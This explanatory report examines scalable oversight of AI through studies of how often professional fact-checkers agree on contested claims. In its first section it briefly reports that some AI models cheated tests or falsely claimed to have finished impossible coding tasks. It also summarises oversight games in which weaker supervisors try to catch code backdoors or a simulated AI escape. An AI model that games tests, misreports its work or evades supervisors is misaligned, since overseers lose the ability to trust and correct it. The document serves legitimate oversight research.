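# Expert Disagreement on Contested Facts and the Limits of Scalable Oversight

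## Why does supervising AI depend on someone who knows what is true?

Scalable oversight is a family of methods meant to let people, or weaker AI systems they trust, supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Nearly all of these methods need a judge, a person or model that decides which answer counts as correct. They also tend to assume that the judge, given enough help, can find the ground truth, which is the correct answer, taken to be fixed and independent of who judges it. This assumption causes little trouble for most questions in arithmetic or programming. Claims in public life are harder to judge, and professional fact-checkers sometimes rate the same claim differently.

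While he was president, Donald Trump said "I've won awards on environmental protection." *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column gave the statement four Pinocchios, the worst rating on its ordinary scale. PolitiFact, another fact-checking organization, rated it Half True, because Trump had once received a personal award for donating land in New York State where he had not built a golf course. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) reports the two verdicts side by side. Suppose a user asks an AI model whether Trump has won environmental awards, and the model's developer wants to reward the right answer. A flat denial fits the Post's verdict, while an answer that grants the award and then qualifies it fits PolitiFact's, so the developer has to choose between them. Training the model to give a longer answer that explains the land donation doesn't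 avoid the choice, because someone still has to decide whether that answer is better than the denial.

### Where the judge comes in

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to shape how a model answers. Human raters judge two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then uses its scores to train the first model on far more answers than people could read. If raters preferred the flat denial on the awards question, the reward model will tend to score flat denials higher on similar claims that no rater has seen. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that this method trains a model to produce work that appears correct to human judges, and that on some tasks human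 approval is poor evidence of correctness.

Scalable oversight tries to give the judge better support. One approach breaks a hard task into smaller ones that a person can check. In another, a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of an even stronger model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) calls this chain "nested scalable oversight". Each step has a judge, and the first matters most because if that person or model has a mistaken idea of what a correct answer looks like, no later step supplies a better one.

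In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The method is appealing because a weak judge may be unable to check what a persuasive system says, but an equally able opponent has every reason to expose the flaws. On the awards claim, one debater could bring up the land donation, and the other could reply that being thanked for donating land is not the same as receiving an award for protecting the environment. The judge might then know every relevant fact and still have to choose between Half True and four Pinocchios. The formal theory of debate depends on assumptions about what such a judge can recognize.

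These methods exist because the judge is weaker than the system under supervision, and the gap widens as models improve. Engels and colleagues studied the effect of this gap by having language models play four games in which one model supervises and another tries to get past it. They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points behind should win about one game in eleven. With a 400-point gap in general ability, they estimated that nested oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% when the supervisor had to spot a backdoor in code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape by an AI from its developer. The rates fell further for stronger systems. The trend deserves more weight than the exact percentages, because the games are much simpler than real supervision and the models, from GPT-4o's generation, have long since been overtaken.

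All four games, however, end with a definite winner. The code either contains a backdoor or does not, and the debate questions came from datasets with an answer key, the recorded labels that an experiment treats as ground truth. The figures therefore measure how often a weaker supervisor finds an answer that is already recorded. Expert disagreement about a claim adds a separate problem that a more capable supervisor will not necessarily solve.

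Bowkis and colleagues describe this second problem by placing tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they couldn't write down the rule. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgment about them is systematically flawed. More capable models increase the danger because their work is more complex and because training them on reviewers' approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

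The same paper reports that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Developers can count these failures because nobody could have completed the tasks honestly. Nobody can count errors on the awards claim in this way until someone decides which verdict was wrong. Bowkis and colleagues write about AI safety research, not politics, but much fact-checking fits their description of a fuzzy task.

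### Professional fact-checking as a test case

A fact-checking organization is a newsroom or nonprofit that publishes checks of public claims. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) counted 437 active projects in 116 countries as of June 1, 2026. The field is shrinking slightly, with 10 projects opening in 2025 and more than 30 becoming inactive. The Washington Post ended its Fact Checker column, which rated claims in Pinocchios, after its longtime author, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout in July 2025.

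Fact-checking organizations are a useful stand-in for the judge that oversight methods require. Their staff do the work full time and show their evidence. Angie Drobnic Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, told the American Press Institute that each check links to the documents consulted and names every expert interviewed. Many organizations also submit to outside review. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) awards a badge to those that pass an external assessment, and IFCN's *The Washington Post Fact Checker* (2023) lists what a holder must show, including nonpartisanship and openness about sources, funding and methods. Two organizations sometimes check the same claim without consulting each other, which gives researchers something close to a repeated measurement. If people with this much practice and time reach different verdicts, a rater comparing two chatbot answers on the same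 subject is unlikely to be more reliable.

Fact-checkers look for claims that sound doubtful and are likely to spread, so the claims they check are not a random sample of the factual questions people ask an AI system. How often fact-checkers disagree is therefore weak evidence of how often they would disagree on simple questions, such as the boiling point of water.

A published verdict may also hide disagreement among the editors who decided it. WRAL, a North Carolina broadcaster, published PolitiFact's rules in *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019). The reporter proposes a rating and agrees on it with an editor. Two more editors then join them to discuss whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, what evidence the speaker offered and how PolitiFact has handled similar statements. The three editors vote, and two votes decide the rating. Holan said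 the panel sometimes splits over neighbouring ratings, such as Half True and Mostly True. The published verdict gives only one rating, both to readers and to any model trained on it.

### The rating scales

The best-known American scales differ in length and in what they measure.

| Organization | Ratings, from most to least accurate | Ratings outside that order |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False, Pants on Fire | Full Flop, for a change of position |
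| *The Washington Post* (until 2025) | Geppetto Checkmark, then one, two, three or four Pinocchios | Upside-Down Pinocchio, for an unacknowledged change of position; judgment withheld |
| Snopes | True, Mostly True, Mixture, Mostly False, False | Unproven, Outdated, Miscaptioned, Correct Attribution, Misattributed, Scam, Legend |

The middle ratings on PolitiFact's Truth-O-Meter depend on how much a statement leaves out. According to the definitions WRAL reproduces, a Half True statement is partly accurate but omits important details or takes things out of context, while a Mostly False statement has an element of truth but ignores critical facts that would change the impression. Editors decide when an "important" detail becomes a "critical" one. The lowest rating, Pants on Fire, is for statements that are both inaccurate and ridiculous, although Markowitz and colleagues observe that being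 ridiculous does not make a claim more false.

The Washington Post Fact Checker's Pinocchios measured how badly a politician had misled people. Kessler's *The Fact Checker Rating System* defines one Pinocchio as some shading of the facts without outright falsehood, two as significant omissions or exaggerations, three as significant factual error or obvious contradictions, and four as "whoppers". The rare Geppetto Checkmark went to statements that were completely true. A statement could get two Pinocchios without any factual error, since a politician can mislead with words that are each literally correct. According to Ballotpedia's *The Washington Post Fact Checker*, Kessler said one Pinocchio could be read as "mostly true". The column could also decline to rate a claim that was too complex or had good arguments on both sides, an option that an answer key with only two labels doesn't have.

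Snopes, which began with rumours and covers far more than politics, has the loosest scale of the three. Propaganda Critic's *Debunking Rumors With Snopes* lists twelve categories, several of which describe the type of item rather than its accuracy. A genuine photograph with the wrong caption is Miscaptioned, and an old story that was once correct may be Outdated. Snopes' *Fact Check Ratings* notes that a rating applies to the specific wording of the claim at the top of the article, so two checks of the same rumour can get different ratings because their editors phrased the claim differently.

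Anyone who wants to compare these scales, or train a model on them, has to convert one into another, and the conversion can create or erase disagreement. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) collected 35,014 checks from PolitiFact and Snopes and sorted them into true and false, counting Snopes's Mixture, Miscaptioned and Scam ratings as false. The Post and PolitiFact agree that the statement about Trump's environmental awards was false if Half True also counts as false, but they contradict each other if it counts as true.

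### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can make raters look more consistent than they are when one verdict is much more common than the other, as is usual in fact-checking. Suppose two checkers each rate the same 100 claims as true or false.

| | Checker B: false | Checker B: true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
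| Checker A: false | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Checker A: true | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree that 82 of the 100 claims are false and 2 are true, so their raw agreement is 84%. But each of them says "false" 90% of the time. If they gave verdicts at those rates without reading the claims, we would expect both to say "false" on 81 claims (90% of 90%) and both to say "true" on 1 (10% of 10%), which is 82% agreement by chance.

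Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that the raters achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (84 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 2 / 18 ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so these two checkers did barely better than chance. In the table, B called false eight of the ten claims that A called true. A developer teaching a model which claims to believe would get almost entirely different lists from A and B. If the checkers had split their verdicts evenly between true and false, the same 84% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

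Correcting for chance agreement also matters in real data, though less dramatically. To prepare their comparison, Markowitz and colleagues had two people independently decide whether each of 513 PolitiFact claims also appeared in the Post's database. The two agreed on 476, or 92.8%. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure closely related to kappa, was lower, at 0.797, because most of the claims did appear and two people guessing "yes" at that rate would often have agreed.

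Kappa falls when nearly all the claims belong to one category, even if the raters are careful, so a low value from such a set is hard to interpret without the raw agreement figure. Unweighted kappa also counts a split between Half True and Mostly True as heavily as one between True and Pants on Fire. A weighted version penalizes distant verdicts more, but researchers have to choose the weights.

### Agreement, accuracy and values

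Neither measure shows whether anyone is right. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. A survey of experts at the time would have found high agreement that the aether existed, although it does not.

Disagreement between experts limits how accurate they can be as a group, but agreement doesn't guarantee any useful level of accuracy. If every claim in the example is either true or false, then exactly one checker is wrong on each of the 16 claims where they differ. That makes at least 16 errors in 200 verdicts, so their average accuracy cannot be above 92%. On the 84 claims where they agree, they might both be right every time or both be wrong every time, and the table does not show which.

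The calculation assumes that each claim has one correct verdict, which can hide disagreement among the people who check it. On August 20, 2019, Senator Bernie Sanders tweeted that 500,000 Americans would go bankrupt that year "from medical bills". The *Washington Post* gave the claim three Pinocchios. Hiltzik (2019), a columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, called it "mostly true". LaCapria (2020), in *500,000 Americans Will Go Bankrupt This Year from Medical Bills?*, a check for the site TruthOrFiction, could not reproduce the Post's rating from the evidence. Ganashree (2021), in *Before the COVID-19 pandemic, 500,000 Americans a year used to go bankrupt*, rated a nearly identical claim Partly True for the organization Logically Facts, but that check quotes the Post's, so it was not made independently.

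The number came from a survey of people who had filed for bankruptcy. As LaCapria recounts, 66.5% of respondents said that medical expenses or work lost through illness had contributed "somewhat" or "very much", and two thirds of 750,000 yearly bankruptcies is about 500,000. The Post objected that "somewhat" might mean "slightly". David Himmelstein, who led the survey, replied that 37% had answered "very much" about medical bills alone, and that one filing often covers a whole household, so the number of people is still half a million or more. A rival group of economists tied only about 4% of bankruptcies to hospitalization. According to Public Health Post's *Clarifying Medical Bankruptcy*, critics said their estimate left out chronic illness and emergency care, and the economists answered that estimating a cause requires isolating a single factor.

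Part of this dispute is factual. Some number of these people would have stayed solvent without their medical bills, though nobody has managed to measure it. Another part is about whether "from medical bills" means that the bills were the main cause or one cause among several. Raymond Kluender, one of the economists, told the Post that the figure "very much depends on how one defines a medical bankruptcy". Evidence can settle the number once someone has chosen a definition, but it can't determine which definition to use. People who accept every figure above could still disagree about whether the system is barbaric, because that is a dispute about values.

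Fact-checkers try to keep values out of their verdicts. Snopes' *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the site's writers treat opinions as unfalsifiable and check only who expressed them. In practice the separation is incomplete, because calling an omission "critical" or an exaggeration "significant" is partly a judgment about what matters. A developer who mislabels a disputed fact teaches the model an error, which better evidence may later expose, but labeling a disputed value teaches the model to take a side, and no later evidence will show that the label was wrong.

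The wording of a claim can also change after a fact-checker has rated it. In 2024 Sanders told a Senate hearing that some 530,000 bankruptcies a year were "connected to" unpaid medical bills, a looser phrase than the one the Post had rated. *Does America Really Have a 'Medical Debt Crisis'?* (Howell and Haislmaier, 2024) disputed that version too.

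## How often do fact-checking organizations check the same claims and agree?

Researchers compare fact-checking organizations by finding claims that two of them checked and deciding which verdicts count as the same. The agreement rates they report range from under two thirds to 100%. Much of that spread comes from the scoring rules, because few disagreements remain when a rule counts Half True and Pants on Fire as the same verdict.

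### Campaign advertisements and broad topics

The highest agreement rates come from Michelle Amazeen, a communication scholar who studied television advertisements in US presidential campaigns. Amazeen (2012), her doctoral dissertation, analysed the 2008 advertisements. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* presents her comparison of the verdicts that PolitiFact, the *Washington Post* Fact Checker and FactCheck.org, a nonprofit project at the University of Pennsylvania, gave to claims in the 2008 and 2012 advertisements. She used claims that at least two of the organizations had checked: 53 from 26 advertisements in 2008 and 97 from 39 advertisements in 2012. Every pair of organizations agreed at least 95% of the time, and all three agreed on each of the 23 claims they had all checked. The percentages work out to about three disagreements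 in 150 claims.

Amazeen counted all degrees of inaccuracy as the same verdict, according to Poynter (2017), a journalism institute. Under this rule, a Half True from PolitiFact agrees with four Pinocchios from the Post, so Trump's claim about environmental awards would count as a match. Two organizations disagree only if one finds a claim accurate and the other finds something wrong with it. Amazeen told Poynter that she merged the ratings because her earlier work had shown "little correspondence" between the two scales, and one Pinocchio did not consistently match Mostly True. That is a good reason not to match the ratings one by one, but it also means that her near-perfect agreement comes from merging ratings on two scales that don't correspond well.

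Chance agreement matters here too, because fact-checkers seldom publish a verdict of true. *Fact-check?* (2026) puts the share at 8% across 39 organizations that publish in English. If Amazeen's three organizations had rated 8% of the advertising claims accurate, chance alone would have produced about 85% agreement, and the observed 98% would give a strong kappa of roughly 0.86. If they had rated only 2% accurate, chance would have produced 96% agreement and kappa would drop to about 0.49. The evidence of agreement beyond chance therefore comes almost entirely from the few claims that at least one organization rated accurate.

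Amazeen's findings became part of a debate about whether fact-checking works. Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued in 2013 that fact-checkers' methods for selecting statements, weighing evidence and reaching judgments fall short of scientific standards. Amazeen (2015) replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that their examples came from outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently. Uscinski (2015) objected in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* that agreement between fact-checkers does not establish accuracy, because shared political bias would explain matching verdicts just as well as shared access to the truth. The advertising data cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

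Morgan Marietta, David Barker and Todd Bowser reached a much less favourable conclusion in 2015. They looked at what the same three organizations had published on three disputed subjects: whether climate change is real, how much influence racism has and the consequences of the national debt. According to the summary by Lee and colleagues (2023) in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, the organizations agreed about climate change and disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed racism. The encyclopedia entry *Fact checking* quotes Marietta and colleagues' finding of "substantial differences in the questions asked and the answers offered".

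Fernández-Roldán, Elías and colleagues (2023), in *Can we detect bias in political fact-checking?*, describe the method as simple tabulations of claims on the same topics, broadly defined. One organization might rate a statement about how fast the debt has grown while another rates a prediction that it will ruin the country, and opposite verdicts would not contradict each other. Comparing by topic shows whether a reader who looks up a subject will get a consistent picture. It is much weaker evidence of whether two judges would rate the same sentence differently, which is the information an oversight method requires.

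### PolitiFact and the Post on the same statements

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, matched individual statements checked by PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. She measured how reliably the two gave the same answer, as a social scientist would with two research assistants who had classified the same material. She used checks of presidential and vice-presidential candidates from September 2013 to November 2016, of which PolitiFact had published 1,178 and the Fact Checker 325. Only 77 statements appeared in both sets.

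Lim converted both scales to five points. The two organizations gave the same rating to 49 of the 77 statements (64%), close ratings to another 22, and ratings further apart to the remaining six (about 8%). *Study Confirms Fact-Checkers Are In Fact Bad at Their Jobs*, an article on the website of the conservative commentator Dan Bongino, describes such a case. Hillary Clinton said in a primary debate that she had never run a negative advertisement about Bernie Sanders. The Post gave the statement one Pinocchio, and PolitiFact rated it False.

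The published kappa was 0.47, according to The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site that cites the paper. Together with raw agreement of 64%, this implies that the two organizations would have matched on about 31% of the statements by chance. Chance agreement is low because the verdicts were spread over five categories, which is why 64% agreement in Lim's data gives a far higher kappa than 84% agreement in the previous section's two-category example. Still, a kappa of 0.47 means that the organizations achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

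Lim found that the organizations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the Half True to Mostly False range. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who only needs to know whether a claim is a fabrication, but the organizations were least likely to agree on the statements for which a judge would most want a second opinion.

### The dispute over "opposite" ratings

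An earlier draft of Lim's paper had caused an argument in May 2017. Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), a post on an economics blog, quotes the draft's abstract, which gave a kappa of 0.52 and concluded that there was "little agreement" in the ratings. The draft covered a slightly shorter period, with 1,135 PolitiFact checks, 240 from the Post and 71 overlapping statements, though some passages gave the overlap as 65 or 70. Journalists noticed the finding that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings", and headlines followed about fact-checkers who couldn't agree on what is true.

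Alexios Mantzarlis, who wrote Poynter's article and had once run a fact-checking site, checked the draft's tables and found no statement with the top rating from one organization and either of the bottom two from the other. Lim had split the five-point scale into two halves and counted ratings in different halves as opposites. The upper half contained True, Mostly True, Half True, the Geppetto Checkmark, and one or two Pinocchios, and the lower half contained everything else. Neighbouring ratings on either side of the dividing line therefore counted as contradictions. In four cases PolitiFact had said Mostly False and the Post two Pinocchios, and in three more PolitiFact had said Half True and the Post three Pinocchios.

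Mantzarlis counted 15 statements whose ratings fell on different sides of the cut, one more than Lim had. If seven of them had adjacent ratings, the other eight must have been rated two or three steps apart. So the draft was wrong to call the ratings opposite, but not every disagreement was a single step. Those eight statements are 11% of the 71, close to the 8% of wider disagreements in the published version.

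Glenn Kessler of the Post said the study had failed to capture a "fuzzy line" between two Pinocchios and three. Angie Holan of PolitiFact thought the matching was too rigid, since two Pinocchios could correspond to Half True or Mostly False, and one Pinocchio to Mostly True or Half True. Under her matching, the four Mostly False cases would count as agreements. Fernández-Roldán and colleagues similarly point out that fact-checkers in several countries use scales with no clear rule for translating one into another. The two newsrooms never shared a single set of written definitions, as research assistants who classify texts normally do. Lim's kappa therefore mixes disagreement about the statements with disagreement about what the labels mean.

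Some disagreements remain under any reasonable translation between the rating scales. Even on Holan's reading, the one Pinocchio that Clinton received for her statement about negative advertising is far from a rating of False.

Amazeen told Poynter that the draft might show fact-checkers to be less consistent outside political advertising, but that it should be peer reviewed before anyone treated the results as valid. The abstract of the paper published in 2018 dropped the phrase "little agreement" and said that the organizations performed fairly well at the extremes. The wording was more favourable because it took into account where on the scale the disagreements fell, even though kappa had fallen from 0.52 to 0.47.

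Lim's comparison can give three quite different answers to the question of how often PolitiFact and the Post agreed.

| Scoring rule | Statements that agree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same point on the five-point scale (published paper) | 49 of 77 | 64% |
| Same half of the scale (2017 draft, Poynter's count) | 56 of 71 | 79% |
| Same or close rating (published paper) | 71 of 77 | 92% |

Which of these figures is relevant depends on what a developer wants the model to do. A developer who wants it to tell true from false would use the middle row, although the dividing line there falls among the most disputed ratings. One who wants it to reproduce a graded verdict would have to start from the 64% figure.

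### Trump's presidency

The example of the environmental awards comes from a study by Markowitz and colleagues, who had far more material to compare. *The Washington Post* tried to record every false or misleading claim that Trump made as president, and its database grew to 30,573 entries. PolitiFact, as usual, chose statements that seemed significant and likely to spread. The researchers searched the Post's database for 513 statements from Trump's presidency that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse. They counted a match if the topic was the same, a few words were identical and the dates were no more than three days apart.

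The database contained 77.4% of the PolitiFact statements. The rate was close to 80% for statements rated Mostly False, False or Pants on Fire, but only 65% for those rated Half True. That gap may have arisen because the data the Post supplied left out anything below two Pinocchios. A statement that PolitiFact rated Half True and the Post considered a slight shading of the facts would look as if the Post had never checked it.

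The researchers compared severity on 109 statements that had both a Truth-O-Meter rating and a Pinocchio rating. The correlation was 0.45, where 0 means the two scales are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, so one scale accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. Merging Pants on Fire with False barely changed the result. The two organizations almost always agreed on statements that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but the Pinocchio ratings for statements it rated Half True looked close to random. Most discrepancies were one category, and six were two categories. This repeats Lim's pattern with a different speaker and period, but with the same two organizations.

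The correlation probably understates how well the scales would match over a full range of statements. Both sets lacked statements from the accurate end of the scale, and a correlation usually shrinks when the data cover only part of a scale. For the same reason, height and weight would be less correlated in a study limited to tall people.

Markowitz and colleagues concluded that the organizations agreed almost completely on whether a statement was true or false. Their main comparison could hardly have shown disagreement, because every statement from PolitiFact was rated Half True or worse and every statement in the Post's database was false or misleading. If the Post had checked one of those 513 statements and found it accurate, it would have been missing from the database, and the researchers would have counted it as a difference in selection. Under Amazeen's scoring rule, the ratings of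 all the matched statements agree by construction.

The researchers tried to get around this limit by searching the Post's database for the 64 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True. They found one, which PolitiFact had rated Mostly True. This was the only part of the comparison with the Post that could have revealed opposite verdicts. It was also narrower than the main search, because it looked only for verbatim matches and would have missed a statement that the two organizations had transcribed differently.

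They also drew 100 PolitiFact checks at random from all six ratings and looked them up at two other organizations. Snopes had covered 8 and FactCheck.org 21, and neither contradicted PolitiFact about whether a statement was true. Both organizations publish favourable verdicts, so a contradiction was possible, but the numbers are small. If PolitiFact and FactCheck.org contradicted each other on one shared claim in ten, a sample of 21 would still show no contradiction about 11% of the time. All eight statements that Snopes had covered were also in the Post's database and at FactCheck.org, which suggests that the claims everyone checks are unusually prominent.

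Finding a match also takes judgment. The two searchers gave the same answer for 94% of the Snopes lookups and 82% of the FactCheck.org lookups before they discussed their differences. A search covering President Biden's first 100 days found 6 of 11 PolitiFact statements in the Post's list. Eleven statements are too few to show whether the overlap differs between the two presidents.

Finally, the four researchers each independently checked ten statements that both organizations had also checked, without consulting any published fact-check. They were unanimous on eight. On the other two, one person believed the statement was false but found the evidence too ambiguous to say so. The sample was small and the Post had already judged all ten statements false or misleading, so the exercise is mainly useful for showing that some careful people wanted an "uncertain" verdict.

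### What the overlap is a share of

Lim reports that both organizations had checked one statement in ten, while Markowitz and colleagues put the share at 77%. Both figures can describe the same two organizations because the researchers used different denominators. Lim's 77 statements give four different rates, depending on the denominator.

| Divide by | Calculation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All checks from both organizations | 154 of 1,503 | 10% |
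| All distinct statements | 77 of 1,426 | 5% |
| The Post's checks | 77 of 325 | 24% |
| PolitiFact's checks | 77 of 1,178 | 7% |

The top row counts 154 checks because each shared statement has two, one from each organization. The second row counts each shared statement once, which reduces the total from 1,503 to 1,426.

The Post's smaller catalogue also limits the possible overlap. Even if all 325 of its checks had matched PolitiFact's, they would have covered only 28% of PolitiFact's catalogue. The actual overlap of 7% is still low, at about a quarter of that maximum.

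With Trump, the sizes were reversed. The Post was trying to catch everything, so its database was likely to include a statement that PolitiFact had picked out. The 397 matched statements are about 1.3% of the Post's 30,573 entries. That comparison is rough because many entries record Trump repeating himself, but it shows that PolitiFact had checked little of what the Post had. Neither 77% nor 1.3% measures how similar the two organizations' interests are.

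The comparison is fairer when every organization chooses from the same list. *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (Gencheva, Koychev and colleagues, 2019) recorded which sentences nine news and fact-checking outlets had each annotated in the transcripts of four 2016 US debates, three presidential and one vice-presidential. Together, the outlets picked 880 of the 5,415 sentences. Of those, 492 (56%) were picked by only one outlet and 388 by two or more, including one picked by all nine.

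The outlets differed greatly in how much they covered. NPR annotated 371 sentences, PolitiFact 253 and *The Washington Post* 95. If each outlet had picked its actual number of sentences at random, we would expect about 1,460 sentences with at least one annotation and about 190 with two or more. The real figures were 880 and 388, so outlets chose the same sentences about twice as often as expected by chance. They share some sense of what needs checking, but only one outlet annotated each of more than half of the 880 sentences. A few of the matches may be weaker evidence of agreement on what to check, because the outlets' notes sometimes dealt with a speaker's biography or behaviour instead of a fact.

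### Larger collections

Newer studies compare many more organizations, too many to match claims by hand. In *FACTors*, Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025) collected 118,112 English-language checks that 39 organizations published between 1995 and 2025. They used a language model to turn each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted two claims as the same if their lists were similar enough. By this measure, 7,327 checks (6.2%) dealt with a claim that another organization also checked. Those checks covered 2,977 distinct claims, or 2.6% of all distinct claims in the collection. Even the organization with the most overlap was the first to check about 80% of its claims.

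Roughly 97% of the claims in this collection have a verdict from only one organization. If the verdicts were used as an answer key, even high agreement between organizations could support very few of the labels.

The matching pairs some claims that differ and misses some that are the same. Altuncu and colleagues set their threshold so that 95% of the matches in a test sample were correct, but did not check the full set by hand. The collection also lacks Reuters, *The Washington Post* and Deutsche Welle, three large organizations whose websites the researchers could not collect. Adding them would almost certainly increase the number of shared claims.

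How strictly researchers define "the same claim" can greatly change how much overlap they find. *Lost in translation* (2023) applied a similar method to fact-checks in many languages and found that 11.7% of them investigated a claim that somebody had already checked. The share of checks with a match rose to 32.4% with a looser threshold and fell to 7.1% with a stricter one. A looser threshold finds more overlap, but it also pairs claims that differ in some detail, and different verdicts on those pairs can look like disagreement between experts.

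*Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality* (2024) examined only whether organizations cover the same subjects at the same time, comparing three in the United States and three in India. Half of their articles had little in common with anything that another organization in the same country had published within 15 days. Differences in how fact-checkers word the same claim therefore don't fully explain the low overlap.

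Altuncu and colleagues did not publish an agreement rate for *FACTors*, though it seems the obvious dataset for measuring agreement on a large scale. *Fact-check?* used their data only to count how often organizations give favourable verdicts. Simply comparing the labels would be unreliable. Organizations phrase their verdicts in many ways, so a second language model assigned about 39% of the standardized ratings, and it was right 85% of the time in testing. If its errors are independent, at least one label would be wrong in about 28% of the pairs where the model rated both checks, before the researchers' manual corrections. That is nearly as high as the total disagreement rate in Lim's data.

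In the largest comparison that reports agreement, Lee and colleagues found 749 matching claims at Snopes and PolitiFact, and the two organizations gave identical ratings to 69.6% of them.

*Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) found even higher agreement on social media. It studied tweets that people had answered with links to professional fact-checks. When a tweet had several fact-checks, an average of 97.9% of them gave the majority verdict on whether it was misleading. The verdict was binary, as in Amazeen's study, so the share agreeing with the majority could not fall below half. The tweets were also ones that somebody thought a published fact-check could settle. The figure is good evidence that fact-checkers seldom contradict each other outright about viral posts, but weak evidence about the harder statements in political debates.

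### Brazil and Portugal

The most direct comparison outside the United States is Lelo's (2023) *Assessing the consistency of fact-checking in political debates*, which examined how five Brazilian organizations checked the 2022 presidential debates. According to Altuncu and colleagues, Lelo analysed 600 checks and found that 142 (24%) overlapped, and that the verdicts agreed in 97 of those 142 (68%).

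Lelo concluded that there was a "widespread lack of consistency". His 68% agreement rate is slightly higher than the 64% that Lim described as fairly good at the extremes and poor in the middle, and almost the same as the rate that Lee and colleagues found before adjustments. The three studies used different scales and ways of matching claims, so the similarity may be partly coincidence. But similar rates appeared in two countries and with several sets of organizations, so the peculiarities of the Pinocchio scale probably don't explain them.

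*Elections and fact-checking in Portugal* (Baptista, Jerónimo and colleagues, 2022) shows why the claims need to be matched. It covers 265 fact-checks from the 2019 and 2022 election campaigns. Polígrafo, an independent fact-checking organization, rated 45% of its claims fully true, compared with 24% at the newspaper *Observador*. On a six-point scale, *Observador*'s ratings were harsher by about three quarters of a point on average, a gap too large to attribute to chance. But the study did not match claims between the two outlets, so the gap could arise because *Observador* grades more strictly or because it picks more dubious statements.

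Even well-matched claims are a selected group, because two organizations chose to check each one. These claims may be more prominent or easier to check than others, so agreement on other claims could be higher or lower. Allen and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by having three fact-checkers rate the same 207 articles.

### The studies side by side

"Not measured" means that the researchers counted shared claims or topics without comparing the verdicts.

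| Study | Material | Overlap | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazeen, 2008 campaign | Three US organizations, 26 advertisements | 53 claims with at least two checks | 98–100%, with all inaccuracy counted as one verdict |
| Amazeen, 2012 campaign | The same organizations, 39 advertisements | 97 claims with at least two checks | 95–100%, by the same rule |
| Marietta, Barker and Bowser | Three US organizations, three disputed topics | All three covered climate change; only PolitiFact covered racism | Agreed on climate change, disagreed on the national debt |
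| Lim | PolitiFact and the Post, 1,503 checks of candidates | 77 statements | 64% identical, 92% identical or close, kappa 0.47 |
| Markowitz and colleagues, the Post | 513 PolitiFact checks of Trump, rated Half True or worse | 77.4% also in the Post's database | Correlation of 0.45 on 109 statements; opposite verdicts almost impossible by design |
| Markowitz and colleagues, other organizations | 100 PolitiFact checks of Trump | Snopes 8, FactCheck.org 21 | No contradictions on true or false |
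| Gencheva and colleagues | Nine US outlets, 5,415 debate sentences | 388 of the 880 chosen sentences | Not measured |
| Lee and colleagues | Snopes and PolitiFact, 22,349 checks | 749 claims | 69.6% identical |
| Lelo | Five Brazilian organizations, 600 checks of debates | 142 checks | 68% |
| *Community Notes vs. Snoping* | Tweets answered with several professional fact-checks | All of them, by design | 97.9% with the majority, on a two-way verdict |
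| *Lost in translation* | Fact-checks in many languages | 11.7% of checks; 7.1% to 32.4% with other thresholds | Not measured |
| Altuncu and colleagues | 39 organizations, 118,112 checks in English | 6.2% of checks, 2.6% of distinct claims | Not measured |

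## Do fact-checkers agree on claims they did not choose?

A claim enters a comparison of published fact-checks only if two organizations each thought it worth checking, found enough evidence to judge it and published a verdict. Reporters can drop a claim at any of these stages, and they would probably have disagreed often about the claims they dropped for lack of clear evidence. Because of this selection effect, agreement on published checks may overstate how often fact-checkers agree in general.

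The preference for easy claims is stronger among claims that two organizations have both checked. Suppose each one publishes a verdict on 90% of the easy claims it considers and 30% of the hard ones. If they decide independently, both will publish on 81% of the easy claims but only 9% of the hard ones, so the ratio between the two rates rises from three to one to nine to one.

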